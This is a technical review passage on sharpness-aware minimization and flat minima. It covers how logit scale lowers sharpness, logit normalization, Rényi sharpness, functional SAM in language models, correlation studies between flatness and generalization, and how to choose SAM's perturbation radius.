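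These results do not show that invariance caused the gains. Elementwise and filterwise normalization gave similar accuracy across radii on a wide residual network, although only the elementwise form cancels separate factors for each neuron. The ellipsoid did better than the box even though both have the same invariance. ASAM also perturbs large weights more than small ones, which could affect accuracy even if no rescaling ever took place.

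Newer comparisons have mostly tested other geometries. Jacobsen and Arvanitidis report that, in aligning representations of different kinds of data, Monge SAM is less sensitive to its settings than SAM and performs better on some tasks. Since Monge SAM does not cancel rescalings, its advantage cannot come from scale invariance. *Navigating Potholes with Geometry-Aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) tests a learned metric on standard supervised benchmarks and uses Fisher SAM in an ablation to separate the effect of geometry in the uphill probe from its effect in the movement of the weights. ASAM applies its metric only to the probe, so its accuracy results cannot separate these effects.

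## How the scale of the outputs lowers sharpness

Adaptive sharpness is the same for networks that differ only by a function-preserving rescaling. But it still depends on the scale of a classifier's logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 3 multiplies every logit by 3. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted classes do not change, but the probabilities move closer to 0 and 1. This higher confidence flattens the cross-entropy loss around examples that the network already classifies correctly.

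### A classifier with one weight

A two-class classifier with one weight w and input 1 gives the correct label the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and its loss is log(1 + e⁻ʷ). The curvature of the loss in w is p(1 − p), which shrinks roughly like e⁻ʷ once w is large.

| | w = 2 | w = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label | 0.881 | 0.998 |
| Training loss | 0.127 | 0.0025 |
| Curvature | 0.105 | 0.0025 |
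| Adaptive curvature (curvature times w²) | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Rise in loss when w shrinks by 5% | 0.0125 | 0.0009 |

The factor w² in adaptive curvature grows too slowly to offset the exponential decay. Adaptive curvature rises until w is about 2.4, where it reaches 0.44, and then falls towards zero. The last row shows the worst-case adaptive sharpness at ρ = 0.05, which falls by a factor of 14. This measure includes the slope of the loss, which is never exactly zero here.

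Changing w from 2 to 6 alters the predicted probabilities, and so the test loss, whereas a function-preserving rescaling does not. Suppose that 10% of new examples with this input have the other label. Both classifiers are then wrong 10% of the time, but the flatter one, with w = 6, has a test loss of 0.60, compared with 0.33 for w = 2.

### Confidence and flatness in trained networks

The same effect appears in deeper networks. Granziol (2020) argues in *Flatness is a False Friend* that when cross-entropy is near zero, the Hessian is a polynomial in the weights times an exponential that shrinks as the logits grow, so networks with large weights and low loss should look flat. Weight decay keeps weights small, so it should make the solution sharper. Under squared error, weight decay can have the opposite effect, as in the example with loss ½(w1w2 − 1)², where it favours the flattest minimum.

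Granziol tested the prediction on logistic regression for MNIST, which has no hidden layers. As weight decay rose from 0 to 0.0001 and then 0.0005, λmax rose from 12.3 to 14.2 and 15.8, while validation accuracy rose from 93.5% to 94.0% and 94.1%. In a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, training without weight decay gave a λmax almost 30 times smaller than training with it, and a validation accuracy more than 5 points lower.

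Output scale is probably not the only cause of that large gap. The wide residual network uses BatchNorm, and weight decay also shrinks its scale-invariant weights, which raises λmax without changing the function the network computes. Logistic regression has no BatchNorm layers, so its smaller differences are clearer evidence of the effect of output scale.

A network can even be flat while fitting pure noise. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, take n evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1 and give each one an arbitrary label. They construct a ReLU network with one hidden layer whose output is +γ or −γ at every training input, with the sign that matches the label. They prove that its λmax is at most a constant times

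(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ)

For n = 100, this expression falls from about 4.5 at γ = 10 to about 0.0004 at γ = 20. The network can therefore memorize random labels and still be arbitrarily flat. Under squared error, by contrast, every network of this type that fits noisy labels exactly must be sharp.

Rescaling layers against each other cannot make a network arbitrarily flat, because the function it computes sets a lower limit on the trace. Raising the network's confidence changes that function, so the limit no longer applies.

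In Qiao and Wang's experiments, gradient descent with a constant learning rate did not reach these memorizing solutions, especially when there were many examples. They also prove a bound on the generalization gap that grows with the norm of the weights. Low curvature alone is therefore not informative about generalization, but it can be when the weights are also moderate.

### Normalizing the logits

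One remedy is to fix the scale of the logits before computing the loss. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, reasoned that a sharpness measure meant to predict classification error should not change when the accuracy stays the same. They therefore divide the logits for each input by their standard deviation across the classes:

f̃_k = f_k / √( (1/K) Σ_j (f_j − f̄)² )

Here f_k is the logit of class k, K is the number of classes, and f̄ is the mean of the logits. The loss is the cross-entropy of the normalized logits. Multiplying the output layer by any positive number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss and sharpness stay the same. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that normalization makes networks with different training losses easier to compare. Without normalization, adaptive sharpness keeps falling towards zero as the logits grow, even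 after the training error has reached zero.

Normalization also discards information. The one-weight classifier is equivalent to one with two logits, w and 0, which normalization turns into 2 and 0 for every positive w. The loss is then 0.127 and the curvature is zero at both w = 2 and w = 6. With two classes, the normalized loss of an example depends only on whether the prediction is right, so only perturbations that flip a prediction can affect sharpness.

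With more classes, the loss can vary more, because the normalized logits also reflect how the classes rank against one another. But the formula rescales each input's logits separately, so it removes differences in confidence between inputs as well as the overall scale. It also caps confidence. With 10 classes, the highest possible probability after normalization is about 0.76, so the loss cannot go below about 0.28. A trained network is therefore not usually at a minimum of the normalized loss, and its worst-case sharpness partly measures slope. Tsuzuku and colleagues call their choice heuristic, since other losses would meet the same requirement.

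### Adding the same vector to every row of the output weights

The output layer has another redundancy, which does preserve the function. Let h be the feature vector that enters the last layer and W that layer's weight matrix, with one row per class. Adding the same vector v to every row of W adds the same number, vᵀh, to every logit. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, as does adding a constant to every output bias. Scaling the weights by their own size does not remove this redundancy, because the change is additive, not multiplicative.

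Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examines what it does to relative flatness, the measure of Petzka and colleagues that multiplies curvature by products of weights. For the last layer and one example, relative flatness is

κ = ‖h‖² Tr(WᵀPW), with P = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where p is the vector of probabilities. A common shift leaves κ unchanged, because P maps a vector of equal entries to zero. In practice, researchers have replaced κ with an upper bound that is easier to compute:

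B = ‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − ‖p‖²)

Here ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm, which changes under a common shift. For example, with three classes, a single feature h = 1, and output weights of 1, 0 and −1, κ is 0.42 and B is 0.98. Adding 10 to each weight leaves the probabilities and κ unchanged but raises B to 148, and B grows without limit as the shift grows.

The choice of B matters for the test in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and Petzka, 2025) of whether generalization requires flatness. The test used grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data well before it generalizes. Networks regularized away from flat solutions generalized later. According to Opazo, the regularizer was B, so its effect depends on an arbitrary choice among equivalent weights.

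A natural reply is to retune the regularizer's strength for each version of the weights. Opazo proves that this generally fails. The gradient of B has one part that enlarges the weights and another that changes how spread out the probabilities are, and only the latter is multiplied by ‖W‖². The resulting change in the predictions has the form

A + cV, with c = ‖W‖²

where the vectors A and V are the same for all weights that differ by a common shift. Retuning the strength multiplies the whole sum by a number, which changes its length. Shifting the weights changes c, which changes its direction unless A and V are parallel. For a single example with fixed features and at least three classes, they are not parallel for almost any set of probabilities. With two classes, the probabilities can only move along a line, so retuning can usually compensate.

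Opazo fixes this by subtracting the mean row from every row of W before computing B. The result is the smallest B among all equivalent weights, and it is still an upper bound on κ. The weights 1, 0 and −1 already have a mean of zero. A common convention instead sets the weights of one reference class to zero. If the reference is the class with weight 1, the weights become 0, −1 and −2, and the squared norm is 5 instead of 2. Averaged over the choice of reference class, this convention exactly doubles B.

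Opazo tested whether the choice of weights affects training by comparing 45 pairs of networks, including small Transformers trained on modular arithmetic and image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. One network in each pair had centred output weights, and the other had a common shift added to those weights that made B 100 times as large. Both started with the same probabilities and took one step with the same data and optimizer state. With B as the regularizer, the probabilities differed after the step in all 45 pairs. In five ResNets trained end to end, the largest difference in a probability was between 0.99 and 1.00. With the centred version of B as the regularizer, the largest difference in the image tests was below 10⁻¹³.

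The factor of 100 was deliberately extreme. In ordinary ResNets without an added shift, B was initially only 10% to 12% above its centred value, and weight decay then closed the gap. But a regularizer that maximizes B can create the problem on its own, because each step multiplies the mean row by slightly more than 1. In a set of five CIFAR-10 runs, Opazo capped the centred version of B but did not constrain the mean row, and the norm of the mean row grew past 1,000 in every run.

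The longer runs did not settle Han and colleagues' question. On CIFAR-10, networks regularized with B were on average 10.6 points less accurate than the controls. Accuracy recovered by 11.9 points after Opazo removed the regularizer and changed the optimizer settings on schedule. The runs did not consistently show memorization followed by late generalization.

Centring does not remove the confidence effect either. Multiplying the centred weights 1, 0 and −1 by 6 raises ‖W‖² from 2 to 72, but B still falls from 0.98 to about 0.36, because 1 − ‖p‖² shrinks proportionally more than ‖W‖² grows.

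### Why SAM helps little in language modelling

Output scale affects training as well as measurement, because an optimizer that minimizes sharpness can lower it by making the network more confident. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, propose this as the reason SAM often does worse than AdamW in language modelling, despite its gains on images.

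To first order in ρ, SAM's update adds ρHg/‖g‖ to the ordinary gradient g. Singh and colleagues split this addition by splitting the Hessian. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, and let y be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For one example,

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σ_k (p_k − y_k)∇²f_k

The term with J is the logit part of the sharpness gradient. It shrinks as the probabilities approach 0 and 1, even if the network is confident in the wrong answer. The sum over classes is the functional part, which contains the second derivatives of the logits. It shrinks as the predictions become more accurate or the logits become closer to linear in the weights. In the one-weight classifier, the logit is linear in w, so all the curvature comes from the logit part.

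The two parts of the curvature can also have opposite signs. For example, if a two-class classifier's logit is the product of two weights, both equal to √2, and it correctly classifies an example with input 1, then along the gradient the logit part is 0.42 and the functional part is −0.12.

Singh and colleagues measured the size of each part throughout AdamW training, using vision transformers on ImageNet and other image datasets, and small GPT-style language models on C4, a large web-text dataset. In the vision models, the two parts soon became comparable in size. In the language models, the logit part dominated after the first few steps. The two parts tended to point in opposing directions in both settings. Because the logit part is also much larger in language models, SAM's correction there pushes mostly towards confidence and sometimes against the functional part.

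Functional SAM modifies SAM to favour the functional part. SAM computes both J and the error p − y at the perturbed weights. Functional SAM computes J there but keeps the error from the original weights, so growing confidence at the perturbed point no longer affects the update. It takes the same amount of computation as SAM. A further change, preconditioning, divides each weight's perturbation by AdamW's running estimate of that weight's gradient size. This shrinks the perturbation along directions with large gradients, where the logit part tends to be strongest.

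The table gives the evaluation loss on C4 for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight. Lower is better.

| Weights | AdamW | SAM | Preconditioned SAM | Preconditioned functional SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.9 million | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.63 |
| 42.5 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.43 | 3.41 |
| 117.9 million | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.63 | Failed | Failed | 2.61 |

SAM was worse than AdamW at every size where it ran, and at 1.2 billion weights it failed numerically. The best ρ for SAM was usually 0.1, the smallest that Singh and colleagues tried, and larger values quickly made it worse. Preconditioned functional SAM beat AdamW at every size, by 0.02 to 0.06, while results varied between random seeds only in the fourth decimal place. But all methods ran for the same number of steps, so the SAM variants used about twice as much computation as AdamW, and the table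 does not show whether they would beat it at equal computation.

The curvature of the trained models fits the explanation. In the 23.9-million-weight model, λmax was 10.6 with AdamW, 2.7 with SAM and 6.2 with preconditioned functional SAM. In the 117.9-million-weight model, SAM also had the lowest trace, 2,236 against 3,299 for AdamW. SAM had the highest loss in both models. The evidence that overconfidence caused this pattern is indirect, because it rests on the dominance of the logit part. The choice of metric may also contribute, because studies of SAM on images usually report accuracy, which does not depend on the scale of the logits, while the evaluation loss of a language model does.

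Newer work suggests that SAM's flatter solutions can still be useful in language models. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 20 to 150 million weights and also found that SAM gave a loss similar to or worse than AdamW's. They then fine-tuned the models on new data and measured how much the loss on the original data rose. For a 60-million-weight model fine-tuned on code, that loss rose by about 0.1 after SAM and 0.5 after AdamW, at the same loss on the new data. SAM kept its advantage when they compared models with equal loss before fine-tuning.

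Watts and colleagues explain why lower sharpness reduces forgetting with the same expansion that links sharpness to curvature. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the loss on the original data rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, so lower curvature along Δ means less forgetting. Because fine-tuning moves the weights, raw curvature has a direct meaning here that it lacks as a predictor of test error. In a model with one billion weights, they used SAM only for the final 50 billion tokens, after ordinary training on 4 trillion. Compared with using AdamW for those final tokens, SAM reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems and by 40% after they compressed the weights to 4 bits each.

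## Whether scale-corrected sharpness predicts generalization

Studies since 2021 have reached opposite conclusions about whether scale-corrected sharpness predicts which networks generalize well, as it should if weight scale were the only problem with sharpness. These studies bear on three separate claims: that flatter networks tend to generalize better, that flatness causes the improvement, and that SAM helps because it lowers sharpness. A correlation between flatness and generalization is direct evidence only for the first.

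### Adaptive sharpness on CIFAR-10

Kwon and colleagues tested their adaptive sharpness on a small wide residual network, WRN-28-2, trained on CIFAR-10. They used all 625 combinations of five values each of batch size (32 to 512), learning rate (0.0033 to 0.33), weight decay (0.0000005 to 0.005) and dropout rate, the fraction of activations randomly set to zero at each training step (0 to 0.5). They kept only networks with more than 99% training accuracy.

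Kwon and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs in which the sharper network has the larger generalization gap minus the share in which it has the smaller one. It is 1 if sharpness ranks the networks in the same order as the gap, 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed. They found a τ of 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness, which means the sharper network had the larger gap in about 59% and 82% of pairs, respectively.

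They also calculated τ among networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, and averaged it over all settings of the other three.

| Hyperparameter that differs | Ordinary sharpness | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Learning rate | 0.563 | 0.577 |
| Weight decay | −0.297 | 0.534 |
| Dropout | 0.102 | −0.092 |
| Average | 0.259 | 0.429 |

The correction made almost no difference for batch size and learning rate. It helped with weight decay, where ordinary sharpness ranked the networks in the wrong order. This is probably because weight decay changes the norm of scale-invariant weights, and adaptive sharpness cancels that norm's effect on curvature. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the correction removes one specific error.

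Kwon and colleagues' result is weaker evidence that adaptive sharpness predicts generalization more broadly. For each measure, they searched radii between 0.000005 and 1 and kept the one that gave the highest correlation. They also used only one architecture and one dataset, and they trained with label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1. Label smoothing limits how far training can enlarge the logits, so it may have suppressed the flattening that comes from high confidence.

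### Vision transformers, CLIP and BERT

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran a broader test in 2023, comparing adaptive sharpness with test error only among networks with the same architecture. They tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with generalization, and a weak one, that the flattest networks generalize well even if some sharp ones do too.

The main pool contained 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet with different augmentation, weight decay, dropout and stochastic depth (skipping random layers during training). Their test errors ranged widely, from 21.8% to 37.2%. A second group had first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger image collection. The third group consisted of the base CLIP model, which was pretrained on images and their captions, and 71 copies fine-tuned on ImageNet with random hyperparameters. The last group was 50 copies of the language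 model BERT that differed only in their random seed. They were fine-tuned on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

The table gives the range of τ over three radii. A positive value means that flatter networks had lower test error.

| Networks | Worst-case sharpness | Worst-case, normalized logits | Average-case, normalized logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, ImageNet only | −0.42 to −0.34 | −0.11 to 0.09 | 0.42 to 0.46 |
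| Vision transformers, ImageNet-21k first | −0.13 to −0.10 | −0.49 to −0.45 | −0.25 to −0.11 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 0.02 to 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.04 | −0.21 to −0.03 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | −0.11 to 0.04 | −0.09 to 0.05 | −0.37 to 0.01 |

Among the 56 transformers, the flattest networks under plain worst-case sharpness tended to have the highest test error. Normalizing the logits removed that trend but did not reveal a useful one. The normalized measure separated networks trained with dropout and stochastic depth from those trained without them, but test error did not differ between the two groups in the same way.

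The values of 0.42 to 0.46 are an exception to Andriushchenko and colleagues' summary that none of the settings supports either hypothesis. Among the 56 transformers, average-case sharpness with normalized logits predicted both test error and error on altered versions of ImageNet moderately well. But the same measure at the same radii gave negative correlations for the transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k. When Andriushchenko and colleagues pooled the two groups, the models pretrained on ImageNet-21k generalized better but were as sharp as the others or sharper.

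The BERT copies are the cleanest comparison because the training method was identical. They performed almost equally well on MNLI but very differently on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on superficial cues. On one part of HANS, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Worst-case adaptive sharpness did not predict this variation, with τ between −0.24 and −0.07 on the three parts tested.

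### Networks that fit their training data

Large ImageNet models rarely reach zero training error. Away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness mostly reflects the slope of the loss, so the weak results might come from incomplete training. To rule this out, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only networks with at most 1% training error. They varied the learning rate, SAM's radius (0, 0.05 or 0.1), data augmentation and mixup, which trains on blends of two images.

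Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, flatter networks had clearly lower test error. Across all the ResNets, the relation mostly disappeared: at the smallest radius, worst-case adaptive sharpness had a τ of 0.30 with normalized logits and −0.36 without. For the transformers, the values were −0.20 and −0.68, and there was no strong positive correlation even within the groups. Many transformers with the same test error differed tenfold in sharpness.

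In the ResNets, ordinary sharpness did as well as the corrected measure. Its worst-case version gave a τ of 0.29 to 0.30 at all four radii. The best adaptive variant also reached 0.30, but most gave a negative τ. Kwon and colleagues had earlier found a gain from the correction, but weight decay accounted for that gain, and Andriushchenko and colleagues did not vary it. The two results are consistent if the correction helps mainly when weight norms differ for reasons unrelated to the function the network computes.

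The conclusion also depends on the radius. For the same ResNets, the τ of worst-case adaptive sharpness without logit normalization rose from −0.36 at ρ = 0.001 to 0.26 at ρ = 0.008. Someone who picked the radius with the highest correlation, as Kwon and colleagues did, would report only the 0.26.

### The learning rate as a common cause

In both architectures, networks trained with a larger learning rate had lower adaptive sharpness, especially within groups with the same augmentation and mixup. Andriushchenko and colleagues established this link by experiment, whereas for ordinary sharpness it follows from the limit of 2/η on λmax.

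Larger learning rates tend to produce flatter networks, so the sign of the correlation between sharpness and generalization depends on the task. A larger learning rate often helps a ResNet trained from scratch, so flatter networks generalize better there. When CLIP is fine-tuned, a larger learning rate moves the weights further from features learned on a much bigger dataset, and the model then copes less well with unusual images. The flatter CLIP models were worse on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong. At ρ = 0.002, worst-case sharpness had a τ of −0.58 with the error on that set.

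Learning rate, batch size, momentum and, in normalized networks, weight decay together control the noise in SGD. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that most correlation studies vary these settings. The positive correlations that Kwon and colleagues found for batch size and for learning rate may therefore reflect the same trend.

### A model where the best measure depends on the data

A measure that cancels scale exactly can still be the wrong one for the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a diagonal linear network, which predicts the sum of x_iβ_i over the inputs x_i. Each coefficient β_i is the product of two weights, u_i and v_i, so the network consists of copies of the two-weight example.

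Let the loss be half the squared error, and assume that the data matrix satisfies XᵀX = I, meaning that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled. At a minimum, the Hessian then splits into one block for each coefficient:

[v_i², u_iv_i; u_iv_i, u_i²]

The trace is the sum of u_i² + v_i² over all coefficients, and λmax is the largest of these terms. Scaling u_i up and v_i down by the same factor changes both.

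To cancel the rescaling, let the region extend in proportion to √(|u_i|/|v_i|) along u_i and √(|v_i|/|u_i|) along v_i. (The paper prints these two widths the other way round, which would not cancel it.) The corrected block has the eigenvalues 0 and 2|β_i|. Apart from a factor of ρ², the two kinds of sharpness become

average case: |β_1| + … + |β_d| = ‖β‖₁

worst case: max |β_i| = ‖β‖∞

These are the ℓ1 norm and the ℓ∞ norm of the predictor. If the widths are instead |u_i| and |v_i|, as in elementwise adaptive sharpness, the results are the sum of the β_i² and the largest β_i².

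All four quantities depend only on the function, but they can rank networks differently. For example, a predictor with coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0) is flatter than one with coefficients (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) by the ℓ1 norm (2 versus 3.2). The second predictor is flatter by the ℓ∞ norm (0.8 versus 2) and by the sum of squares (2.56 versus 4).

The most useful norm depends on the true coefficients. If most of them are zero, a small ℓ1 norm is a good sign, because it favours solutions that use few inputs. If they are all of similar size, a small ℓ∞ norm is more informative.

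Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a problem with 200 coefficients, 90% of them zero, using different learning rates and starting weights. The corrected trace closely matched the ℓ1 norm and predicted test loss better than the ordinary trace did. The corrected trace and the corrected λmax could even be inversely related. Even the best measure reached a τ of only about 0.8, in a model simple enough to solve by hand. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, nobody knows which norm suits the data.

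### Rényi sharpness

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, report a strong and consistent correlation using a different kind of measure. They argue that the size of the Hessian's eigenvalues matters less than how unevenly they are distributed. For the weights of one layer, divide each eigenvalue λ_i by the trace to get a share p_i. The Rényi sharpness of order α is then

−(1/(1 − α)) · log(p_1^α + … + p_n^α)

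The measure is lowest when all eigenvalues are equal and reaches its maximum of zero when a single eigenvalue makes up the whole trace. Multiplying the layer's weights by c divides every eigenvalue by c² but leaves its share of the trace unchanged, so layerwise rescaling does not affect the measure.

Rényi sharpness is quite different from the original idea of flatness. With α = 2, it is −1.39 for a layer with eigenvalues (10, 10, 10, 10) and −0.06 for a layer with eigenvalues (1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). The second layer counts as sharper, although its loss rises at least ten times more slowly in every direction.

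Rényi sharpness is also invariant to fewer rescalings than elementwise adaptive sharpness. Suppose two neurons each contribute one eigenvalue of 1. Doubling the first neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged, but the eigenvalues become 0.25 and 1, and the Rényi sharpness rises from −0.69 to −0.39. So if Rényi sharpness does predict generalization better, the reason cannot be that it is invariant to more rescalings.

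Zhang and colleagues trained ResNets and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. On the CIFAR tasks they combined two optimizers, three learning rates, three batch sizes and five values of weight decay, for 90 settings. In all six tasks, Rényi sharpness had a higher τ with the generalization gap than the trace, SAM's sharpness, ASAM's sharpness and several other measures. They then tested the measures on the 56 vision transformers and 72 CLIP models that Andriushchenko and colleagues had used, and found a strong correlation only for Rényi sharpness.

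Part of the disagreement comes from how Zhang and colleagues chose the order α. For individual layers and for the whole network, they computed the measure at about 30 orders and plotted the one with the highest correlation. They gave SAM's and ASAM's sharpness a similar advantage by picking the best of 13 radii. Selection probably does not explain the whole result, since the fixed orders 0.5 and 1.5 gave robust correlations on average over the layers.

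The choice of prediction target may matter more. Zhang and colleagues predict the difference between test loss and training loss, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues mainly predict test error. In the one-weight classifier, higher confidence widened the loss gap but lowered the curvature, so raw curvature predicts the gap with the wrong sign. Dividing by the trace removes any overall shrinkage of the Hessian, which could be why Rényi sharpness predicts the loss gap well. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw similar trends for the generalization gap and for test error, but they did not test Rényi sharpness.

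One of Zhang and colleagues' own results fits this explanation. Their second generalization bound grows with the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, and the proof then treats the trace as a constant because rescaling can change it. When they measured the log-determinant for whole networks, it correlated negatively with the generalization gap in all six tasks (coefficients between −0.20 and −0.61), the reverse of what the bound suggests before the proof removes the trace.

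In transformers, geodesic sharpness is invariant to more symmetries than adaptive sharpness is, but the sign of its correlation with the generalization gap still varies between tasks.

### Whether flatness causes good generalization

A causal test would change sharpness while holding everything else about training fixed. The correlation studies instead vary hyperparameters that can affect both sharpness and generalization. Han and colleagues' grokking experiment came closer, but its regularizer depended on an arbitrary choice among equivalent weights.

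Theoretical results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Wen and colleagues showing that flatness provably implies generalization in some settings, but that in others a model can be as flat as possible and still fail to generalize. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* proves that flatness is linked to generalization when it is measured after treating equivalent networks as one. Theorems of this type can show that flat solutions generalize well under certain assumptions, but not that sharp solutions generalize poorly.

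*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives guarantees for an idealized learner that minimizes training loss, sharpness and weight norm together. It argues that this combination is more robust than sharpness alone because simple rescalings that lower sharpness often raise the norm. They do so in scale-invariant layers, but in the two-weight example λmax equals the squared norm at every minimum, so the two rise and fall together. In both cases, the learner cannot gain by moving to very unbalanced or very large weights.

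Sharpness can also rise for reasons unrelated to poor generalization. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained small networks to separate two rings of points. As they moved the rings closer together, the minima became sharper by two scale-corrected measures, relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, but every network still classified all the test points correctly. The function has to change more abruptly between closer rings, so small changes in the weights matter more. Because this comparison is between different datasets, it does not show that flatness is irrelevant among networks trained on the same data.

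A second experiment is harder to interpret. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with up to 100% random labels and measured sharpness using the original labels. The Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.03 to 283, probably mostly because the labels changed. A network that has memorized random labels gets most of the original ones wrong, so it is far from a minimum of the loss on the original labels. Relative flatness, which under cross-entropy depends on the predicted probabilities and not on the labels, rose by only 40%.

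### Whether SAM works by lowering sharpness

Foret and colleagues found that SAM lowers λmax, but Mason-Williams and colleagues found that it often raises scale-corrected sharpness while improving accuracy. For each of ten random seeds, they trained networks with and without SAM, weight decay and augmentation, using the same starting weights and data order. This design shows how each method affects sharpness and accuracy, but not whether the change in one causes the change in the other.

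The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. For both sharpness measures, a higher number means a sharper minimum. Calibration error is the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

| SAM radius | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no SAM) | 100% | 72.0% | 0.186 | 0.032 | 35 |
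| 0.0025 | 100% | 73.3% | 0.176 | 0.023 | 22 |
| 0.005 | 100% | 74.2% | 0.167 | 0.082 | 58 |
| 0.025 | 100% | 77.4% | 0.124 | 0.065 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.107 | 75 |
| 0.25 | 93% | 83.5% | 0.026 | 8.7 | 4,876 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 62.9% | 0.079 | 14.8 | 4,156 |

Test accuracy rose with SAM's radius up to 0.25, and the most accurate network was far sharper than the one trained without SAM. At the smallest radius, SAM slightly improved accuracy and flattened the minimum. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that no single level of sharpness is best. They argue that a sharper minimum can reflect a more complex function with tighter boundaries between classes.

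Confidence is a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. The Fisher–Rao norm measures how strongly the loss on each example changes when all the weights grow by the same percentage. In the one-weight classifier it is w(1 − p), which falls from 0.24 at w = 2 to 0.015 at w = 6. Relative flatness also shrinks as the probabilities approach 0 and 1. Both measures are therefore low when a network fits its training data with extreme confidence, and they rise when SAM prevents that confidence.

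The table is consistent with that account. Both measures increase most between radii of 0.05 and 0.25, where the network stops fitting all its training images, by factors of about 81 and 65. At radii up to 0.05, training accuracy stays at 100% and calibration error falls steadily as the radius grows, so the networks become less overconfident. Comparing networks with equal training loss, or normalizing the logits, would show how much of the increase remains.

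The same caution applies to data augmentation. Augmentation alone raised test accuracy to 88.6% and the Fisher–Rao norm to 3.9, with 99% training accuracy. Augmentation with SAM raised test accuracy to 90.8% and the norm to 5.6, with 98% training accuracy. All the test accuracies are modest for CIFAR-10, where Kwon and colleagues' ResNets reached at least 93% with ordinary SGD, so the results may not carry over to well-tuned training.

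SAM sometimes lowers these measures. On TinyImageNet, it raised the test accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-18 from 50.3% to 53.7% and lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.48 to 0.43. But in the language models that Singh and colleagues trained, SAM lowered λmax and raised the loss. Across tasks, then, SAM's effect on accuracy is not consistently related to its effect on any one of these measures.

Training methods built on new sharpness measures do not settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues' method, RSAM, is designed to lower Rényi sharpness. A ResNet-56 trained with it reached 75.7% test accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 74.9% for SAM, 75.2% for ASAM and 72.6% for SGD. To save computation, RSAM estimates the Hessian from squared gradients, so its perturbation lies along the gradient, as SAM's does, and differs only in length. The gain over SAM may therefore come from a better perturbation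 length rather than a more even distribution of curvature.

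## Choosing the perturbation radius for a new architecture

The best radius for SAM can differ thirtyfold between networks of the same size. Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, searched for the best ρ on ImageNet for ResNets, vision transformers (ViTs) and MLP-Mixers, which process image patches with fully connected layers and no attention. They settled on 0.02 for ResNet-152, which has 60 million weights, and 0.6 for Mixer-B/16, which has 59 million. (The B stands for the base size and the 16 for patches 16 pixels wide.)

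A poorly chosen radius can lose much of the accuracy that SAM would otherwise add. Without SAM, Mixer-B/16 reached 66.4% accuracy. The usual default radius of 0.05 raised this to 69.5%, and 0.6 raised it to 77.4%. For ViT-B/16, accuracy was 74.6% without SAM, 77.5% at 0.05 and 79.9% at the best radius, 0.2.

### Why one radius means different things

The number of weights matters because ρ is the length of the whole perturbation. Random noise with standard deviation s on each of k weights has a length of about s√k, which is why the generalization bounds for SAM and ASAM tie ρ to √k. In ResNet-50, with 25 million weights, a radius of 0.05 moves each weight by about 0.00001 (root mean square). ViT-B/16, with 87 million weights, needs a radius of 0.093 for the same movement per weight, which is 1.9 times as large. But the tuned radii, 0.02 for ResNet-50 and 0.2 for ViT-B/16, differ by a factor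 of 10.

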